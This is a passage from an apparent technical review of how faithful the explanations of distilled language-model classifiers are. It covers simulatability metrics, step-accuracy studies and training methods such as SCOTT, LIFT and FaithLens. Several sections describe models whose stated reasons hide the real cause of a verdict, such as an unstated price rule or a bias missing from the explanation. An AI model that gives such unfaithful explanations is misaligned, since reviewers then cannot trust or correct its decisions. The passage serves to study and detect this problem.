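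ConsisGuard's advantage over GuardReasoner is also small. The 7-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner by 0.8 points on prompts and 0.4 on replies, but it started from a different base model, Qwen2.5. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which GuardReasoner uses, the resulting model scored 80.59 on prompts and 80.86 on replies, slightly below GuardReasoner's 80.82 and 81.22.

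### Predicting the verdict from the explanation

Another way to check an explanation is to hide the verdict and ask a reader to predict it from the explanation. An explanation has high simulatability if it helps the reader do this. But an explanation can score well just by stating the verdict. For example, "This order is fraudulent because it looks suspicious" lets the reader predict the verdict perfectly but provides no other information.

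Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction, which researchers later applied to distilled students, including CasCoD's. They trained a small language model as the reader and had it predict each verdict three times: from the case alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, it "leaks" the verdict. They then calculated the gain separately for each group:

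LAS₁ = accuracy with case and explanation − accuracy with case alone, for leaking explanations

LAS₀ = the same difference, for the other explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose the shop tests explanations for 1,000 orders, half of which the student flagged. These are the reader's correct predictions:

| Explanation | Orders | From the order alone | With the explanation | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
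| Leaks the verdict | 900 | 630 (70%) | 891 (99%) | +29 |
| Does not leak it | 100 | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) | −20 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 941 (94.1%) | +24.1 |

The explanations improved the reader's predictions by 24.1 points overall. Those that gave the verdict away improved predictions by 29 points, but the others made them worse by 20 points. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is ½ (29 − 20) = 4.5.

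Leaking the answer is not itself a fault in an explanation, because a good reason for calling an order fraudulent usually makes the verdict obvious. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85 percent of the time on one set of questions and 97 percent on another.

The adjustment is less reliable with only two labels. A reader who must choose between "fraud" and "legitimate" will guess right half the time from an empty explanation, and the method counts those explanations as leaking. The group that doesn't leak then contains only explanations that led the reader to the wrong verdict, so a negative score for that group is unsurprising. The shop should report both groups and their sizes, and let the reader answer "can't tell" when it sees only the explanation.

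Hase and colleagues also compared ways of producing explanations. One model learned verdicts and explanations as separate tasks, the format Hsieh and colleagues later used for distillation. On e-SNLI, the reader predicted 93.7 percent of this model's verdicts from the case and the explanation, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak the verdict tended to mislead the reader. Explanations from a model that received its own verdict before explaining it scored 4.3, about the same as human explanations.

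Explanations that were post-hoc by design scored better on simulatability. The metric thus measures how well an explanation communicates the verdict, and a student model's explanation can do this well even if the model reached the verdict by different reasoning.

### Predicting verdicts on similar cases

A harder version of the test gives the reader the verdict and asks what the model would decide about a similar case. Stating the verdict no longer helps, since the reader already knows it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this version on 18 large and small language models. The models made yes-or-no decisions about records from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. For each record, the researchers picked another real record that differed in at most two features. Five other models then predicted the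 decision on the second record, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers correctly predict 80 percent of decisions without explanations and 84 percent with them, the explanations remove 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20 percent. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence that the explanations contain some information about the model that wrote them, beyond good general reasons for the answer.

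Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes of the two groups of pedestrians were swapped, it had the car swerve. The smallest models did worst. For a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 15.1 percent of explanations were highly misleading, compared with 7.4 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version. None of these models was a distilled classifier, but the result is a reason for caution about very small student models.

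This test could expose the price rule. A reader who believes the explanation of the 940-dollar order will expect the student to flag a 640-dollar order that also has a new device and a distant address, but the student will approve it. The shop can find such pairs in its logs without altering an order or running the student again. As with edited orders, some pairs must have one order inside the price range and one outside it.

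### Readers that ignore the explanation

Most of these studies use language models as readers because people are slow and expensive. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models on altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations improved both groups' predictions, but how much they helped depended strongly on how the researchers altered the questions and how capable the reader model was.

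A capable reader model may also solve the task itself and make little use of the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave reader models examples of a text classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and had them predict its decisions on new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the new texts, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. On several datasets, readers scored above 70 percent when given only a task description and the category names. They must have predicted at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Explanations added little to the readers' scores.

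Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents readers from relying on what the names mean, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which category a label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only named the predicted category. It outscored every genuine method they compared, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

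They recommend testing on a larger share of the classifier's errors, including a dummy explanation as a baseline, and using several reader models. For the shop, errors matter most because a good reader model can often recognise fraud without an explanation. An honest order that the student wrongly flagged is more informative, since the reader model can predict that verdict only by knowing something about the student.

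### Ratings called "faithfulness"

Many published faithfulness scores are ratings that people or judge models give after reading an explanation. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect hateful and propagandistic memes. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning traces for training and was given the correct labels. Two judge models and a group of human annotators rated quality from 1 to 5. "Faithfulness" meant that the reasoning was grounded in what the meme visibly contains, and "plausibility" meant that it matched human judgment.

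| Average rating | Hateful memes, faithfulness | Hateful memes, plausibility | Arabic memes, faithfulness | Arabic memes, plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.63 | 4.65 | 4.28 | 4.29 |
| InternVL3.5 (judge) | 4.78 | 4.61 | 4.82 | 4.68 |
| Phi-3.5 (judge) | 4.56 | 4.24 | 4.75 | 4.40 |

The human ratings for the two qualities are almost identical. The judge models separated them a little more, but they also rated the text against the meme. Kmainasi and colleagues state that the judges' scores measure the quality of the traces as training material, not the faithfulness of the model's reasoning when it classifies. The judges could not have assessed faithfulness because they read text written by GPT-4.1, and the classifier trained on that text is a different model. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but that only shows that they understood the question in the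 same way.

Human raters can also favor explanations that leak the answer. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanations from crowd workers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer, and the adjusted simulatability score had no clear relationship with the ratings.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) use "faithfulness" to mean the extent to which the intermediate steps logically support the final answer. Models that had this property before reinforcement learning improved on new problems even when the training data was scarce or mislabelled, while models without it tended to memorise the training answers. Wang and colleagues call this property decision entailment, and it doesn't concern what caused the answer.

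The explanation of the 940-dollar order would score high under both definitions. A shop that receives a faithfulness score from a vendor should therefore ask what instructions the raters received and whether anyone tested how changing the reasoning or the case affected the verdict.

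## How faithful distilled students are compared with their teachers

A student could copy its teacher's wording without the computation behind it, or pick up the teacher's errors and biases along with its skill. To measure how distillation affects faithfulness, a researcher would run the same causal tests on the teacher and on the student before and after distillation. Published studies rarely test all three. Most compare only two, and many measure whether the student's text is accurate or resembles the teacher's, not whether it is faithful. The evidence comes from exam questions, puzzles and synthetic tasks, and none of the experiments below tested a fraud or moderation classifier.

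### Predicting the teacher's and the student's answers

In *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2024) compared a teacher's explanations with those of five students. The teacher was the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, the students were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and the questions came from 27 difficult reasoning tasks. They measured simulatability, which is how many percentage points an explanation added to a reader's accuracy in predicting the model's answers.

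| Model | ChatGPT as reader | GPT-4 as reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 41.1 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| Student, plain imitation | 40.8 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| Student, SCOTT | 36.2 | 29.4 | 32.8 |
| Student, full trace and bare answer as two tasks | 36.2 | 25.8 | 31.0 |
| Student, Hsieh and colleagues' two-task format | 6.6 | −0.1 | 3.25 |
| Student, CasCoD | 40.8 | 31.6 | 36.2 |

Students trained by plain imitation scored an average of 3.4 points lower on faithfulness than their teachers, and nearly all of the drop occurred with GPT-4 as the reader. The two-task format, which produces the explanation and the answer in separate runs, did far worse. Developers who choose that format for its accuracy should expect less faithful explanations.

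The scores are a weaker measure of faithfulness than the paper's label for them implies. Dai and colleagues cite the leakage-adjusted measure of Hase and colleagues, but their own formula doesn't adjust for leakage. The score also depends on how well a reader can guess the model's answers from the questions alone, and a teacher's answers may be easier or harder to guess than a weaker student's.

CasCoD, the researchers' own method, is meant to stop students from settling on an answer before they reason. In one of their examples, the question is why someone brought a swimsuit to a ski resort, and the right option contains the word "swim". A student can match the words and then write reasoning to suit. CasCoD therefore splits the training in two. In one task, the student reads the question and learns to write the teacher's reasoning, with the answer removed. In the other, it reads the question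 and the teacher's reasoning and learns to give the answer:

L = −(1 − α) log P(r | x) − α log P(y | x, r)

Results were best with α at 0.3, which puts more weight on the reasoning. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the weights, the loss is almost the same as the ordinary loss for a student that reasons first, although training on the two parts separately worked better than combining them in a single pass. The answer task still includes the question, so the student can match "swimsuit" with "swim".

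To check whether early answers did less harm, the researchers forced each student to answer before reasoning. On one collection of unfamiliar tasks, when the early answer was wrong, the plain student was still wrong after reasoning 79.7 percent of the time, and the CasCoD student 73.3 percent. When the early answer was right, the plain student was still right after reasoning 47.5 percent of the time, and the CasCoD student 57.4 percent. But the CasCoD student was also more accurate on these tasks (37.0 percent against 28.7), and a more accurate student would do better on both measures even if its early answer had just as much influence.

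### Fine-tuning and early answers

Fine-tuning can weaken the link between reasoning and answer even without a teacher. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied versions of Lanham and colleagues' tests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before and after fine-tuning. They cut each trace after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its steps and checked whether the model still gave the same final answer.

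After fine-tuning on medical exam questions or on common-sense questions about short texts, Llama generally gave the same answer more often when its reasoning was cut short, so the later steps mattered less. Replacing those steps with filler gave a similar result. Fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But GPT-4's answers mostly stayed the same after early cuts even before fine-tuning, so the small effect doesn't mean that its reasoning was faithful to begin with.

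Lobo and colleagues trained on answers without reasoning, except on one set of mathematics problems, so their result applies best to a model trained only on labels and later asked for reasons. Some of the decline also came from the models' writing getting worse. In one printed example, the fine-tuned Llama repeats nearly the same sentence about a patient's painful eye in step after step, and cutting text like that can hardly change the answer.

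*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* found a different effect on questions from the same medical exam. Training on a teacher's reasoning weakened the student's initial preference for its eventual answer. It also slightly delayed the step after which the answer no longer changed and was clearly ahead of the alternatives, from 1.35 to 1.69 on average. The paper concludes that the student doesn't simply choose an answer and then add reasoning to support it. Still, the student's traces in the main experiment averaged seven steps, so most of the text probably came after the answer had settled.

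### Better answers, less accurate steps

The main experiment in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* tested whether reasoning steps were factually correct. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2. After distillation, the researchers split one reasoning trace for each of 1,273 exam questions into steps. They gave a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, one step at a time with the question and correct answer, and told it to ignore tone and confidence and look only for factual errors. A clinical expert separately checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

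| Percent | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, single answer | 72.9 | 76.3 | – |
| Correct, most common of 64 answers | 74.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Steps with errors, judge model | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Same, where both students answered correctly | 22.1 | 37.5 | – |
| Steps with errors, clinical expert | 27.4 | 40.7 | 2.4 |

After learning from a teacher whose reasoning had fairly few errors, the student gave better answers but made more factual errors in its reasoning. The exact error rates depend on the judge, but every judge and the expert found an increase. GLM-4-32B abstained more readily, declining to rule on most steps, and found errors in 9.7 percent of the rest before distillation and 17.3 percent after. Most of the gap remained when Kimi-K2.6 could not see the correct answer.

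Most of the accuracy gain came from questions the student had nearly answered correctly before distillation. Distillation turned 159 wrong majority answers into right ones, and in 123 of those the right option had been the student's second most common choice. A small shift in probability is enough to change which of four options the student chooses most often, but it doesn't give the student the medical knowledge needed for every statement in its explanation.

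Larger students also got worse, but by less. Step errors rose from 31.5 to 37.9 percent at 14 billion parameters and from 22.8 to 30.6 percent at 32 billion. Errors didn't rise on school science questions with short explanations. Distillation reduced errors in Mistral-7B, a weaker student, from 56.5 to 49.1 percent. The researchers conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer places few constraints on a long explanation and the student is capable enough to imitate an expert's style without having the expert's knowledge.

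A fraud verdict has only two possible values, so it constrains the explanation even less than a choice among four diagnoses does. A similar decline is therefore plausible in fraud detection, though the study did not test this. The shop has one advantage over a hospital, which is that a program can check many of the student's statements against the order, such as that the device is new. A person needs to check general claims, such as that thieves favour a particular delivery district, because a program can't easily confirm them.

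None of this measures faithfulness. Suppose the student flags an order because it misread a three-year-old account as three days old. If its explanation cites a three-day-old account as the reason, the explanation is faithful even though the age is wrong.

### Correct answers after wrong reasoning

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) tested the effect of training models on deliberately wrong reasoning. The questions were about supplied passages, such as which employer a person worked for during another job. Simple rules generated a reasoning trace that named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. A second training set kept the correct answers but used traces with the wrong type and an irrelevant fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training.

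| Question set | Student | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
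| bAbI QA | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on wrong traces beat those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. An irrelevant fact can't lead to the right answer, so these students had to find the answer in the passage and, in effect, learned to disregard their own traces. For the two smaller students trained on wrong traces, the researchers found no significant association between a correct trace and a correct answer. This doesn't prove their conclusion that the two are independent, and one result (2.93, against a threshold of 3.84) was not far from significant.

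This case was extreme because every training trace was wrong, but ordinary filtering produces a milder version of the same problem. In the earlier calculation for the shop, 41 percent of the approved-order traces that passed the filter were unsound, although all of them had correct verdicts. A student could learn from such examples that the reasoning and the verdict need not be connected, and this might not show in its accuracy.

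Bhambri and colleagues also had 100 people rate four kinds of training trace, with 25 people rating each. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate students in all but one case, but raters gave them only 3.31 out of 5 for showing why the model reached its conclusion. The correct rule-generated traces scored 4.86 and produced the least accurate students. These ratings measure plausibility, but they suggest that the traces that train students best may not be the most suitable ones to show a reviewer.

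### Copying the style of reasoning

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether students write more on harder problems, as their teacher does. Across six kinds of task, they compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people took to solve the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and 0.34 for six students distilled from it, lower than the 0.53 for the corresponding models without this distillation.

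The students were more accurate than those models (90.0 percent against 85.7) but used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a fixed multiplier that students apply to easy and hard problems alike. They fitted the figure to averages, so it doesn't show that every problem received the same increase. The lower correlation is better evidence that the students copied the teacher's long reasoning without learning which problems needed it. Neither number shows whether the reasoning caused the answers. But the shop shouldn't treat a long trace as a sign of a difficult order, or use length to decide which orders go to reviewers, without checking that length predicts errors.

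Other details of style transfer more easily than accuracy. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter student that learned to summarise and label articles. The student picked up its reasoning teacher's specific wording and ability to find an article's main point, but not its faithfulness, which here means sticking to the source. It still invented material when articles were short. A fraud-detection student with the same weakness might cite precise details that aren't in the order.

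Some evidence suggests that students learn more than style. *Thought anchors* are sentences in a trace that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measured which sentences drew the most attention inside a 3-billion-parameter student and its teacher as each read 128 of the teacher's traces. Distillation increased agreement between the two models on every measure, in one case from 0.70 to 0.78, so the student had learned something about which sentences matter when it reads the teacher's text. The experiment didn't test whether the student uses those sentences when it writes its own traces.

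### When answers improve before traces

How long the student trains may also affect whether its reasoning matches its answers. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic tasks. In one, the model has to find which of several people is tallest, and its trace should list their heights before it names one. The researchers tracked a simple gap during training:

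gap = share of correct answers − share with both a correct trace and a correct answer

The gap was near zero at first, because the models got almost nothing right. It widened as they began to give correct answers after wrong traces, and closed late in training. The gap was larger and lasted longer on harder versions of the tasks. Averaged over all questions, the intermediate values became accurate faster than the answers, so the models weren't simply slow to learn the facts in the trace. Pengmei and colleagues think the models learned shortcuts to the answer even when they had the knowledge to follow the steps.

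If reasoning also improves later than answers in distillation, a developer who stops training as soon as answer accuracy levels off could release a student whose reasoning is still less accurate than its answers. The evidence is indirect, because distilled students start from pretrained models and usually train briefly, whereas these models trained for up to 200,000 steps. On the sorting tasks, the answer score gave credit for partly correct orderings, which probably widened the gap between answer and reasoning scores. The gap also measures only correctness, so closing it wouldn't show that the trace caused the answer.

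A developer can easily check whether longer training helps by saving several versions of the student during training and running the trace-swapping test on each, with the same few hundred orders. If verdicts depend more on the reasoning in later versions and accuracy holds up, longer training is worthwhile. However, it is unlikely to remove the price rule as long as the price helps to predict the labels, because the shop's traces never mention the price. In the synthetic tasks, by contrast, the correct trace contained everything needed for the answer.

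### What else passes from teacher to student

A student can match its teacher on the intended task and still differ from it elsewhere. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) attribute such differences partly to training text that has few examples of rare situations, and partly to the student's limited capacity. They propose making a small correction to the student after distillation, using pairs of good and bad responses. In small GPT-2 models, this improved scores for truthfulness and ethical judgment by 1.6 to 8.6 percent. The correction changes which responses a model prefers, and the researchers didn't test its effect on explanations.

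Stereotyped associations can also become more common. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with matching general-purpose models on about 3,460 prompts, using a language model to judge whether responses were stereotyped. Under neutral instructions, 4.91 percent of the general-purpose models' responses were stereotyped, compared with 10.50 percent of the distilled models' responses. Under instructions that encouraged bias without naming a group, the rates were 1.82 percent for the general-purpose models and 8.75 percent for the distilled models.

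Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. Their main comparison leaves out the teachers, so the increase in bias might instead come from distillation weakening restraint the students had learned earlier. The change was also uneven, since toxic language rose only from 17.7 to 20.3 percent under neutral instructions and the distilled models leaked less private information. These results all concern final responses, so they don't show whether the bias appeared in the reasoning.

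A classifier could easily inherit a bias that its explanations don't mention. Suppose the teacher is more likely to label a comment sarcastic when it names a particular religious group, but the reasons in its traces are always tone and insinuation, never the group's name. The student then learns to flag comments about that group more often and to leave the group out of its explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment showed that larger models already omit biases from their explanations in this way. Reading the training traces wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because each one might look reasonable by itself.

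*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a way to trace the wording of a distilled student's explanations. It takes a sentence the student has written and compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student before distillation each give it. If a sentence about sarcasm was likely for the teacher and unlikely for the student before distillation, it probably came from the teacher. The method doesn't show where the student's verdict came from.

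To find the source of the verdict, the platform can change the group's name in 1,000 sincere comments and run all three models. Suppose the original student changes 30 verdicts, the teacher 90 and the distilled student 85. The bias then probably comes from the teacher's traces, which the platform should correct or replace. If the teacher had changed only 30, the platform should check its own labels and which comments the filtering kept. In either case, it should count how many of the distilled student's explanations for the 85 changed verdicts give the group's name as a reason.

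## Training methods meant to make the explanation faithful

Ordinary distillation trains a student to write like its teacher and to give the correct verdict, and it can do both without giving a faithful explanation. Researchers have tried to make explanations faithful by changing the training examples, by training on the scores of faithfulness tests, and by limiting what the verdict can depend on.

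### Teaching the student to follow an opposing argument

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, started with the teacher's text. Of 100 explanations by GPT-3, 42 percent added nothing to the question and 37 percent didn't justify the answer. To get more relevant text, they used contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that become likelier when the teacher sees the correct answer instead of a wrong one. The teacher picks the token t with the highest score:

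score(t) = log P(t | case, correct verdict, text so far) + log [P(t | case, correct verdict, text so far) / P(t | case, wrong verdict, text so far)]

Suppose the teacher is explaining why the 940-dollar order is fraud. The word "customer" has a probability of 0.40 under either verdict, so it scores −0.92. The word "unfamiliar" has a probability of 0.20 if the verdict is fraud and 0.02 if it is legitimate, so it scores 0.69 and the teacher chooses it. On a set of yes-or-no questions, annotators judged that 63 percent of the contrastive explanations supported the answer, compared with 48 percent of ordinary ones. But the method makes the explanation depend even more on a supplied answer, which is the problem that Peng and colleagues measured.

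The student then trains on two kinds of example. In one, it learns to write the teacher's reasoning r and give the correct verdict y. In the other, the teacher has argued for a wrong verdict y′, and the student reads that argument, r′, and must give the wrong verdict:

L = −log P(r | x) − log P(y | x, r) − log P(y′ | x, r′)

For the 940-dollar order, the reasons in r are the new device and the distant address, and the reasons in r′ might be that the account is three years old and that customers do send gifts to relatives. The order x is the same in both. The table shows the last two terms of the loss for three possible students.

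| Student | P(fraud) after r | P(legitimate) after r′ | Loss on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the price | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Ignores the text and hedges | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| Follows the text | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The price alone can't produce both verdicts, so training pushes the student to read the argument. However, Wang and colleagues put a keyword in front of each example to mark whether its argument is right or wrong. With only two labels, the student could judge the order by its price and reverse the verdict whenever the keyword marks a wrong argument, without reading either argument. A shop could prevent this by leaving the keyword out.

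The students in the study don't seem to have relied on this trick alone. They had 3 billion parameters and learned from a 20-billion-parameter teacher. Wang and colleagues randomly replaced half the tokens in each student's reasoning and measured how far accuracy fell. A student trained on explanations written by people lost as little as 1.1 percentage points, so its answers depended little on its own reasoning. Training on opposing arguments made students more sensitive to the replaced tokens, including on a true-or-false task, and left their accuracy about the same. Their answers also improved more when the reasoning was better, which would help a developer who wants to correct verdicts by correcting the text. But in Dai and colleagues' later comparison, SCOTT's explanations scored slightly below those from plain imitation.

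Even when the method works, it changes only how the student gets from the reasoning to the verdict, so the price can still determine which reasoning the student writes.

### Separate models for reasoning and answering

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured how much an answer depends on the reasoning and how much on the question. They wrote an altered version of each question, such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" in place of "Vulcan", and generated reasoning for both versions. They then mixed the pairs:

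indirect effect = accuracy(original question, original reasoning) − accuracy(original question, altered reasoning)

direct effect = accuracy(original question, original reasoning) − accuracy(altered question, original reasoning)

A high indirect effect means the answer depends on the reasoning. A low one can mean that the model did not use the reasoning, or that it corrected a mistake in it. On school mathematics problems, the indirect effect was 21 points for GPT-4 and 56 for ChatGPT. GPT-4's was lower partly because it often identified the altered steps as wrong and returned to correct ones.

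The FRODO training method uses two small models. The first writes the reasoning, and is trained through direct preference optimisation to produce correct reasoning rather than reasoning that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. The second reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. It is trained on correct and opposing reasoning, as in SCOTT, with an added loss meant to make its score for the correct answer clearly higher after correct reasoning than after opposing reasoning.

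With 3-billion-parameter models, the indirect effect on StrategyQA was 39.9 points for FRODO and 32.2 for ordinary training on reasoning. The gain on QuaRel was smaller, from 29.2 to 31.2. Part of the StrategyQA gain may come from accuracy, because a more accurate model can lose more points. FRODO answered 82.1 percent of the StrategyQA questions correctly, and the ordinary model 65.1 percent. The answering model also sees the question, so it can answer without using the reasoning. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't cover the model's internal reasoning.

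SCOTT and FRODO used models that are now obsolete, and both needed a larger model to write the opposing arguments. Later researchers also altered the reasoning, but used the resulting test scores to choose training data.

### Training on the effect of each step

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, automated the process so that a model can train on its own text:

1. The model answers a question and writes its reasoning.
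2. A program replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from a related subject, reworded to match the original style.
3. The model continues from the replaced step to a new answer.
4. The step's score is log P(original answer | original reasoning) − log P(original answer | altered reasoning).
5. The model trains on the altered traces that score between 0.5 and 8, with more weight on higher scores. It learns only from the text after the replaced step, so it doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

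A score of 0.5 means the replacement made the original answer about 1.6 times less likely, and a score of 8 means about 3,000 times less likely. The model had typically ignored or corrected the inserted fact when the score was below 0.5, and the text was typically incoherent when the score was above 8.

The table compares LIFT with the same models trained on correct answers without reasoning. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

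| Model and questions | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, LIFT | Step score, answers only | Step score, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 77% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 87% | 91% | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 87% | 86% | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 50% | 41% | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 90% | 87% | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90% | 90% | 0.59 | 1.12 |

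Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's 9-point drop on GSM8K exceeds their stated margins of error. The comparison may also overstate LIFT's benefit. Lobo and colleagues found that training on answers alone can weaken a model's dependence on its reasoning, so the comparison models may have scored lower than untrained ones would have.

LIFT has a built-in tradeoff between accuracy and the step score. To protect accuracy, it adds the correct answer to the end of many altered traces, which teaches the model to reach the right answer after its reasoning has gone wrong. When Swaroop and colleagues gave those answers no weight, Qwen3-8B's step score on GSM8K rose from 1.33 to 3.14, but its accuracy fell from 87 to 39 percent.

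A higher score isn't always an improvement, either. One of their examples asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast dance music, at a funeral. Before LIFT, replacing any step had no effect on the answer, which they interpret as post-hoc reasoning. Afterward, each replacement made the answer about 20 times less likely. But the question itself supplies all the facts, so a model that can read them has good reason to ignore an irrelevant sentence in the reasoning. If such a sentence can change the verdict on an order whose details are all in the input, the shop's student has become easier to mislead. The shop should therefore want verdicts that respond only to relevant changes.

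Producing LIFT's training data from 1,000 questions took about 24 hours on one high-end processor for each of the two larger models. Training took ten minutes.

### Rewarding an explanation that helps a reader

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain why. They call a claim "faithful" if the document supports it, so the word does not describe the model's explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model earns one point for a correct verdict, one for the required format and one for the quality of the explanation. The explanation earns its point if a second, untrained 8-billion-parameter model picks the correct label after reading the document, the claim and the explanation.

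The reward did improve the text. Without it, GPT-4.1's rating of the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness fell from 90.4 to 84.7, and the average F1 fell from 86.4 to 85.7.

The quality point measures whether an explanation leads another model to the right answer, not whether it states what caused the verdict. The explanation doesn't even have to agree with the verdict. Suppose the shop's student wrongly flags a legitimate order because it costs 940 dollars. An explanation that supports approval would earn the point despite contradicting the verdict, while one that states the price rule might lead the other model to answer "fraud" and earn nothing. Si and colleagues thus offer a way to train helpful explanations, but a shop would still have to test whether they are faithful.

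### Computing the verdict from stated findings

A developer can also restrict what the verdict depends on. In a concept bottleneck model, one component describes the case using a fixed list of findings, and another computes the verdict from those findings alone. Suppose the shop flags any order with at least 2 points:

| Finding | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| New device | Yes | +2.0 |
| Distant delivery address | Yes | +1.5 |
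| Account older than one year | Yes | −1.0 |
| Total | | 2.5 |

The rule has no other input, so the table fully explains why it output "fraud". If the device were familiar, the total would be 0.5 and the shop would approve the order. This last step is faithful by construction, so it doesn't need to be tested.

The findings have no such guarantee. A language model filling in the table might label a borderline address "distant" because the order costs 940 dollars. The rule's explanation would then correctly show that the address counted against the customer, but not that the price had led the model to choose that label. A shop can prevent this by using an ordinary program to calculate the findings from the relevant fields.

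In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model to detect hate speech and replies that oppose it. Social scientists chose a list of adjectives, and a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters judged whether each one described the text. Each adjective's score was the probability the model gave to "yes", and a small network used the scores to classify the text. The system reached an average F1 of 0.69 across five datasets.

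For the comment about the new neighbours, the language model might give "sarcastic" a high score because of the group's name. The verdict would depend on that score, but the score itself would be a post-hoc finding. The platform can check for this by changing the group's name in sincere comments and seeing whether the "sarcastic" score changes.

The small network is also harder to read than a table of points, because the weight of each adjective depends on the scores of the others. A short list of the most important adjectives may therefore leave out something that mattered. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues gained another 1.8 percent on average by also giving the classifier an ordinary encoding of the text, but the verdict is then no longer guaranteed to depend only on the adjectives. Their network has only about 76,000 trained parameters, but the full system has to run the large model for every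 adjective on every comment, which would take a lot of computation at a platform's volume.

### Citing the cells behind each step

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each step. The models first imitated about 1,000 traces from a larger teacher and then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

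R = answer + 0.3 × valid citations + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × brevity

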